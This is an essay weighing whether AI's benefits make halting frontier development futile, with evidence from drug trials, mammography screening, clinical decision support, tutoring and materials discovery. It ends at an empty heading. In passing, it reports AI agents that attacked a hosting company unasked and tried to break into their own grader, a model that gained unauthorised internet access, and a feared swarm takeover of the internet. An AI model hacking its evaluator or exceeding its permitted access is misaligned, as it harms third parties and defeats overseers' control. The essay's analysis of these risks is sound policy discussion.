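# Do AI's potential benefits make it futile to stop its development, and should effort go into building it safely instead?

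## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are building systems that several of their own leaders call dangerous. Many people who accept the danger still hold that nobody can or should stop this work, because the expected gains in medicine, education, materials design and other fields are too large. They think effort should go into making the technology safe instead. Critics want governments to stop the development of the most powerful systems, or at least slow it.

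Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the latest clear statement of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The essay appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

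A halt stops work that makes the most capable AI more capable, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. A pause is a halt that its proponents mean to be temporary. Amodei rejects both and makes two separate claims about a halt. The infeasibility claim is that companies and governments would not adopt one and keep to it. The undesirability claim is that a halt would be wrong even if they could keep to it. He does want to slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, which he calls pacing.

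### What frontier AI can do, and what people fear from it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models on very large amounts of data and measure the effort in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations the training takes. A single model can write software, answer medical questions, or work as an agent, carrying out a long series of actions with little supervision. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures.

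By late 2026 frontier models were contributing to research, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* gives examples from Anthropic. In October the company reported that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks. The model proposed a design, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of the designs improved on published circuits by a factor of ten or more. Unreleased Claude models also helped develop an algorithm relevant to lattice-based cryptography, which two major security standards use. Anthropic was reporting on its own products, however, and some claims about AI research were made before anyone had verified them. In November a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with Claude's help.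 The proof was still unverified when Common Dreams covered the claim in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an earlier essay from September, Amodei (2026) lists the dangers of AI as loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Alignment research addresses loss of control by studying how to make an AI system pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. In one example of loss of control, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through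 a network of hijacked computers.

He also worries about speed. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because companies use it to build the next generation of AI. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable systems, which then do the same.

Estimates of how likely the worst outcomes are depend on judgement. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that its own models get out of control from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026). The two judgements are compatible, since Anthropic was rating its own models and Hinton was speaking of AI as a whole.

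### OpenAI's two statements of 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used similar wording before Amodei did, in a February 2023 post on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, but OpenAI defined it more strictly, as systems "generally smarter than humans". The company wrote that because the upside of AGI is so great, it did not believe it was "possible or desirable" for society to stop its development "forever", and that society and the developers would have to work out how to get it right.

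The word "forever" narrows OpenAI's claim considerably, because it leaves room for a temporary stop. In the same post, OpenAI expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. It also used AI's large upside to conclude both that stopping forever is undesirable and that it is impossible. The upside bears directly on whether stopping is desirable, but it affects whether stopping is possible only through what it leads people to do, and OpenAI did not explain that link.

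Three months later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever gave more reasons in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. They no longer used the word "forever". Besides the size of the upside, they cited the yearly fall in the cost of building superintelligence, the rapid rise in the number of actors building it, and its being part of the technological path the world is on. They argued that stopping it would therefore require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

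Yet in the same post they proposed an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect and restrict any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable, and they suggested an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability. Such an authority would already have much of what it needs to enforce a halt on frontier AI. The surveillance objection is therefore weaker against a halt confined to the largest projects than against one that has to reach small developers. That difference will shrink as dangerous systems become cheaper to build, because inspectors will have to watch more developers.

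### From the pause letter to the autumn of 2026

The first call for a pause to attract wide attention came between OpenAI's two posts. On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, during which developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. OpenAI had written in its February post that "at some point" it might be important to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

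More than 31,000 people signed the letter, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Altman and Amodei did not. Some researchers in AI ethics, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, opposed it because they thought it drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing.

No general pause followed. Albergotti reported in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that six months later, companies and consumers had only accelerated their adoption of AI. Aguirre (2024), writing for the institute in *The Pause Letter*, said that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He also saw a burst of government activity in the same year, including an American executive order on safety testing, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Union's AI Act. The episode is some evidence for the infeasibility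 claim, but it is narrow, because the request that competing companies ignored had no penalty attached and no government tried the moratorium that the letter named as the fallback.

Later campaigners asked for more. A public statement in the autumn of 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. By September 2026 there were bills to ban it in the United States and Britain, as Perrigo (2026) described in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

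The companies' leaders also changed their positions, though not as far. When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him. In November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, asked the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Amodei's second essay also contained proposals for legislation. On the day it appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own essay, which asked society to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human capabilities. The limit would rise in steps, so it would not halt development, but somebody would still have to enforce it. Altman and Brockman had written OpenAI's statement of May 2023 with one other person, and at that time they had thought the technology very hard to stop.

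Some legislators thought this was too little. Democratic Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei the same evening by pointing to a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### The argument in six steps

Put together from these statements, the argument runs as follows.

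1. The gains from AI are very large.
2. Large gains give many actors, companies and states alike, reason to continue. (This depends on step 1.)
3. So no halt will hold. (This depends on step 2, and is the infeasibility claim.)
4. A halt would also forfeit the gains. (This depends on step 1 but not on steps 2 or 3, and is the core of the undesirability claim.)
5. The size of the risk depends on how people build AI. (This depends on none of the earlier steps.)
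6. So effort should go into building AI safely. (This depends on step 5 together with either step 3 or step 4.)

The "either" in the last step makes the argument harder to refute than it first looks. If a critic shows only that states could keep a halt, or only that the losses from one would be bearable, a defender can fall back on the other objection. Both objections depend on step 5, however. If no method of building superintelligence makes it safe, the failure of every halt would be very bad news, not a reason for confidence in safety work. The gains would also be in doubt, since people must survive the technology to enjoy them.

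Two of the steps also depend on premises that their defenders seldom state. Many actors may have reason to continue and still stop together, if they fear the result enough and can check on one another. The Future of Life Institute argued in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that nobody wins by developing a system that nobody can control. The claim that a halt forfeits AI's benefits assumes that they will come from future frontier models, but Aguirre sees no reason to think that medicine and science need vastly more powerful and opaque systems. He would invest in narrow AI and in general-purpose systems that people can control. Even if a benefit does require frontier AI, a pause would delay it, which is a smaller loss than forfeiting it, except for the people who die waiting.

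Amodei defends step 5 at the greatest length. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He expects one company's care to spread through what he calls a race to the top, in which a company with good safety practices gets its competitors to match them. For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this method works best for the leading company, and that a company that leads also speeds up the field.

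Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work will make AI turn out well. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, because he does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Neither denies that choices matter, but both doubt that care is enough without much more time. Step 5 therefore supports continuing less strongly than it seems to, since pausing is also a choice about how to build AI.

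Amodei's three reasons only partly match the steps. The benefits belong to steps 1 and 4, and the possibility of safe building belongs to step 5. His remark about authoritarian states counts against a halt by democracies alone, but much less against a halt that authoritarian states also keep. None of the three shows that a general halt is infeasible. The argument for that claim comes from the reasons OpenAI gave in May 2023, which were falling costs and the growing number of builders.

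### What "stop" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "stop", which covers proposals with little in common. OpenAI's first statement was about stopping forever, while the pause letter proposed stopping for six months. Many current proposals fall between the two and would lift the halt when a condition is met, not on a set date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. An argument against ending AI development permanently does not refute such a plan.

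A temporary halt also raises the question of timing. Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and that extra time is worth far more now. The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar argument, which did not persuade him, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). In this argument, if careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones, they can use that lead only once, so they should use it just before dangerous systems arrive, when there is most to learn. Alexander doubted that there would be a lead left to use, because rivals had caught up with OpenAI's products within months. He also objected that the plan relied on companies starting to behave responsibly when the stakes were highest.

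The effect of stopping also depends on who stops. A single company may lose its place to competitors, and a single country may lose its lead to a rival state, whereas an agreement among all of them is meant to remove the fear of falling behind. Lifland would first have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

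Hardly anyone in this debate proposes to stop all AI. The signatories of the pause letter said they did not want "a pause on AI development in general", and the institute said the limit could apply to training runs above a compute threshold that only a very small number of developers could reach. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current, safe applications. Amodei writes of "stopping or pausing AI development" without distinguishing a halt on frontier training from a ban on all AI. His point about lost benefits is overwhelming against a ban on all AI, but against a halt on frontier training it has to rest on the benefits that existing models and narrow AI cannot deliver.

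Finally, "infeasible" can mean that a halt is impossible or only that it requires sacrifice. One company can stop for a while. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them gained unauthorised access to the internet, and it said the pause hurt its competitive position. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both companies chose short interruptions that they could end when they liked. A halt of several years that rivals must also observe is much harder, and how hard depends on how much each of them expects to gain by continuing.

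## What AI has delivered so far in medicine, education and materials

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly accelerate economic growth and create a world of abundance. That would put the cures between 2031 and 2036. No study done today can confirm or refute this forecast, but studies can show what AI systems have already done for patients, pupils and manufacturers, and how long a discovery takes to reach them.

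The best evidence comes from medicine, because medical researchers routinely run randomised trials. These trials assign people by chance to the new treatment or the usual one, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment.

### A drug candidate found with AI

Rentosertib is an experimental treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. About five million people worldwide have the disease, and they survive for three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that leads the research on patients. Existing drugs slow the damage but cannot halt or reverse it.

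The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to predict which protein a drug should block, a protein called TNIK, and then used a generative AI system to design molecules that would block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company went from the target to a molecule worth developing in roughly 18 months, and then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

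Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported the next trial, this time in patients, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. It was a phase 2a trial, a small study mainly meant to test safety and look for early signs that a drug works. The researchers randomly assigned 71 adults in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, while all kept taking their usual medicines. They also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in those on placebo.

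These averages come from groups of only about 18 people each. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* gives 95 per cent confidence intervals (ranges of values compatible with the data) of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group. A rough calculation from these figures puts the difference between the groups at about 119 ml, with an interval from slightly below zero to nearly 250 ml. The drug may therefore work very well or not at all. The quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive, although patients on 60 mg reported some improvement in cough. Rare side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

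A molecule with results like these is still a drug candidate. Regulators want larger and longer trials that show whether it works and whether its harms are acceptable, and many candidates that do well in a small trial fail in a large one. Twelve weeks is too short to show whether an effect lasts in a disease that kills over several years, and 71 patients are too few to reveal uncommon side effects. Several promising targets for this disease have already failed to produce an effective treatment.

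Doctors gave the drug to the first patient in the phase 3 trial in September 2026. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reported that Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and follow them for 52 weeks. The trial will mainly measure how quickly they lose lung capacity. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects final approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions", according to Insilico Medicine (2026). That would put approval in 2029 or 2030.

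In *AI Meets IPF*, which appeared with the phase 2a results, Insilico Medicine wrote that no drug discovered with AI had yet completed clinical testing successfully. It also said that AI had cut its average time from starting a project to choosing a candidate to 13 months, against an industry average of two and a half to four years. If these figures are right, AI saves between one and a half and three years at the start of development, but doctors must still follow each patient for a year in phase 3. Rentosertib is a promising result, but a cure for most major diseases by 2036 is still a forecast. Achieving it would require many more candidates to enter human trials within the next few years and succeed there, or the trials themselves to become much faster.

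### Breast screening and other detection tasks

AI has a better record at finding disease than at curing it, and the largest trial took place in Sweden's breast screening programme. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. In the MASAI trial, AI software first rated each mammogram and sent it to one radiologist or two, then helped them find suspicious areas. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. After exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

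*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews all three published analyses of the trial. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, an increase of about 29 per cent. Their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller difference that could still have been due to chance, so the result became stronger as the trial grew.

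Radiologists who find more cancers at screening may still miss others that matter more, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. They had decided in advance to call AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher. The confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so AI narrowly met this standard. The trial shows that AI support did not make interval cancers much more common, but not that it made them rarer.

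Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so screening with AI caught more cancers without raising the false-alarm rate.

Experts disagree about whether women benefit from having these additional cancers found. Screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm, and treating those harms women without helping them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the gain is genuine, because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The figures support his caution. AI helped radiologists find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women,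 but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional tumours would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Only longer follow-up can show how many would have become dangerous later.

Trials of other detection tasks follow a similar pattern. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez describes, software that flags growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Adenomas can turn into cancer, but most of the gain was in small ones, and the researchers did not measure how many patients later developed cancer. In a trial with 243 stroke patients, software that spots blocked arteries on scans and alerts the care team brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes, but the trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

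In cancer screening, AI has already helped find more cancers and saved radiologists time, although nobody has yet shown that it saves lives. The screening software is narrow AI, which matters for judging what we would lose by halting AI development.

### Advice to clinicians

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can comment on almost any medical problem, so in principle it could improve care far more widely than software that reads one kind of scan. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat patients.

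The researchers randomly divided 103 clinical officers into two groups. Both groups typed their notes into the same record system, but for 52 officers OpenAI's model GPT-4o checked the notes in the background. A green signal meant no problem, yellow a minor problem and red a critical one. The officers could read the model's advice and were free to ignore it. The study enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

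An AI tool for clinicians can catch serious mistakes. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose clinical officer thought he had a cold until the software prompted her to check his heart. A specialist then confirmed a congenital heart defect. The clinical officer said she would have missed it on any other day.

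But patients did not clearly do better over the whole trial. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

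WEMU reported this as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The figure is easy to misread because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, and the decrease appears only after adjustment. There was good reason to adjust, since the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. But the adjustment means that the size of the estimated benefit depends partly on a statistical model.

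Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but their results make an effect that large unlikely. They estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, said that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Small benefits could still be worth having because the model costs only four cents per patient, but they would be very hard to prove.

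The officers' notes did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged a diagnosis or a treatment plan appropriate were over 70 per cent higher in the AI group. The researchers call this strong evidence of better care, but it is weaker than that because the physicians were grading written notes. The system let officers copy its suggestions into those notes, so the notes could have improved more than the treatment did. Consistent with this, the researchers found no difference in whether officers used antibiotics correctly, or in how often they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure.

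Officers also left much of the advice unused. In 1,000 cases with red alerts, they followed it fully in only a fifth, although the physicians who reviewed the cases rated it mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent. But following more of the advice is not always better. In an earlier study of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians found that the AI had made actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent of visits, and more than half of these reached the final notes. In 8.0 per cent of visits, the tool completely removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes. That is 118 visits, compared with 67 in which its harmful advice reached the final notes, but these counts do not reflect how severe each harm or risk was.

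Doctors in rich countries have had similar trouble turning a model's knowledge into better decisions. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 American physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with GPT-4. Their median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent. A more recent Harvard study compared OpenAI's model o1 with doctors on 76 emergency patients in Boston. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that the model made the right diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases from the first information available, against 50 to 55 per cent for the doctors. Both had the same written information, so the doctors could not use what they would normally learn from seeing a patient. The researchers tested diagnostic accuracy, not whether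 patients recovered.

Sánchez suggests that how much a model helps doctors depends on how easily they can check its output, which could explain why they gain so little from a model that outscores them. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on a scan in a moment. But to check a proposed diagnosis, a doctor has to do much the same reasoning as without the model, and may not be able to tell when the model is right. He presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it.

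Doctors can also trust AI too much. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that even the very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent. The experimenters had made wrong suggestions far more common than they would be in practice, so the size of the effect does not carry over to clinics. A study of four Polish centres raises the worry that doctors may lose skill when they rely on AI. After the centres introduced AI for colonoscopies, their doctors found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study had no control group and covered only three months before and three months after the change, so other factors may explain the fall.

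*Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes the effects of such tools on clinical decisions and patient outcomes as uncertain. AI advice to clinicians is still only promising. Most of the evidence concerns models that are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may give better advice. But a better model would not by itself solve the problem in the physicians' trial, where the model was already much better than the doctors using it.

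### Education

Individual tutoring works, but few schools can afford it, so a cheap AI tutor is attractive. In 2024 the World Bank tested one in a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, where secondary school pupils practised English with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot while teachers guided them. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reported that pupils randomly given a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a final test than those without one, a large effect for so short a programme. However, the comparison group had no after-school lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of extra teaching time. The test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the programme had taught.

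An experiment at a Turkish high school had a more worrying result. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand pupils practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers, or only their books and notes. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised pupils' scores by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version by 127 per cent. But when all the pupils then took an exam without AI, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17 per cent worse than those who had used only books and notes, probably because they had let the chatbot do the work.

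The hint-giving version avoided this harm, but its users, who had done much better during practice, did no better in the exam than pupils without AI. The Nigerian and Turkish results are compatible, since the programmes differed in subject, in the teachers' role and in what the comparison group received. Together they suggest that an AI tutor can help when teachers organise its use, and that schools should judge it by what pupils can do without it. AI tutoring is therefore promising, but it has not yet delivered gains across school systems.

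### Materials

Better batteries, solar cells and computer chips all depend on new materials, and in late 2023 AI seemed to have found many of them. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) presented GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts whether a crystal would be stable or decompose into other compounds. GNoME produced 2.2 million candidate structures, of which the researchers listed about 380,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

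On the same day, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) described the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. There, software chooses a recipe, robots mix and heat the powders, and another program analyses the product with X-rays and proposes a new recipe if the first one fails. The team reported that in 17 days the laboratory made 41 of the 58 materials it attempted.

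Chemists soon challenged both results. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) concluded from the A-Lab's X-ray data that the lab had made no new materials. The paper argued that the automated analysis was unreliable and that many of the products were known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than the predictions assumed. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

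The most striking claim of an economic benefit came from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials once they had an AI tool. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal, so the paper should no longer count as evidence for or against a benefit.

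The remaining achievement is a faster way to produce candidates, as in drug discovery. A predicted crystal becomes useful only after somebody has made it, confirmed its structure, found a valuable property and shown that it can compete with existing materials on cost. Neither GNoME nor the A-Lab showed that a material had passed all of these steps. Their predictions may help chemists decide where to start, but the large gains in this field are still only forecast.

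### Estimates of the total gain

Economists' estimates of AI's total benefits differ enormously. Daron Acemoglu of MIT gives one of the lowest in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect within ten years by the average saving on each. He assumes that AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks and that companies will find this profitable for about 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He expects total costs on these tasks to fall by an average of about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade.

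Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs (2023), in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, expected AI to raise annual world output by about 7 per cent over ten years. They also based their estimate on tasks, but assumed that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work and that most displaced workers would find other productive jobs.

Amodei's forecast of greatly accelerated growth goes beyond both. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They found this plausible if AI can replace human labour in nearly all work, including research, but did not think anyone could be confident of it. AI systems would then make discoveries that increase production and improve AI, and these gains would lead to further growth. Acemoglu leaves this possibility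 out because he does not expect AI to transform science within ten years.

The estimates therefore differ mainly in how much work they assume AI will do, especially whether it will do research. Acemoglu based his estimate of the tasks AI can help with on the models of 2023, so it is probably too low now. His doubt about how quickly companies can profit from those abilities has held up better, since GPT-4 could already outscore physicians, yet they gained almost nothing from using it. A similar delay weakens the highest estimates. If AI multiplies the number of drug candidates but each still needs years of trials, the trials will limit how fast new treatments reach patients.

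## Which benefits a halt would forgo

A halt on frontier AI would forgo only the benefits that need general models more capable than existing ones. Some other benefits need only wider use of existing models, and some can come from narrow AI, which the main halt proposals would largely leave alone.

| | Wider use of existing models | Narrow AI | Further frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | General models that check clinicians' notes for missed diagnoses | Software that reads mammograms or designs drug molecules | An AI scientist that plans and directs most biological research |
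| Education | Chatbot tutors that give hints, in lessons that teachers organise | Programs that drill one skill, such as pronunciation | No clear example |
| Materials | Laboratory tests of crystals that AI has already predicted | More accurate crystal predictors, and robots that make the crystals | An AI scientist that finds a useful material and works out how to make it cheaply |

Education is the hardest field to classify. A tutor that can answer any question is a general model, so narrow AI is useful for little beyond drills. It is also hard to name an educational benefit that needs a more capable model than those of 2026, which already handle the school syllabus well. A more capable chatbot would not have solved the problem in the Turkish experiment, where pupils let the chatbot do their work, because it would do that work even better.

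### Aguirre's case for tool AI

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people can have nearly all of AI's benefits without AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the top human level. He wants developers to instead build what he calls tool AI, which lacks at least one of these properties and stays under human control. AlphaGo, for example, plays Go better than any person but can do nothing else. A general model that answers questions but doesn't act on its own could also qualify, so tool AI is a wider category than narrow AI.

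Aguirre argues in the essay's ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, that people have barely begun to use the models they have. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" without any larger successors. Some of the best scientific systems are small. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Aguirre sees no need for a data centre full of digital geniuses when millions of human researchers could do more with better tools.

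Webb's remark is one economist's judgement, and Acemoglu based his far lower estimate on models of about the same generation. The trials with clinicians support both Webb's view that much of the models' ability goes unused and Acemoglu's view that turning that ability into results is hard.

Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, which he considers a real drawback. His claim is therefore mostly about which benefits people could eventually have, and much less about how soon. He also admits that the three properties are hard to separate, because developers who push one very far tend to increase the others. Amodei expects the largest medical gains from the kind of drug-discovery system that reads the whole literature, plans its own experiments and learns from the results, but such a system would come close to what Aguirre wants to prohibit.

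### What a halt would leave alone

Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction in their draft agreement. Companies could keep running existing models, and the draft permits and encourages research on medical diagnostics, drug discovery and materials science, as long as the research does not advance general capabilities. Education is not listed, but it could count as one of the "other specialized applications" that the draft also allows.

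Most narrow systems would also fall below the draft's limits on training compute. Developers would have to report training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations and could not exceed 10<sup>24</sup>. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so by Aguirre's ratio AlphaFold took about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>, a fiftieth of the reporting level. But some newer biological models used far more compute. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took slightly more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A successor of that size would need an exemption. The agreement's technical body could grant one for medical technology, but either the United States or China could veto it.

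The draft would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and on better ways of training general models. Hospitals and schools could keep using the models they have, but those models would improve and get cheaper more slowly than they do now.

Supporters of a halt acknowledge that it would slow AI's benefits. Barnett and Scher (2025) list this as a drawback in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, and they think researchers might need decades to establish that development can safely resume. With a delay that long, many people now alive would never receive the benefits that depend on frontier progress.

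### General models that produce research

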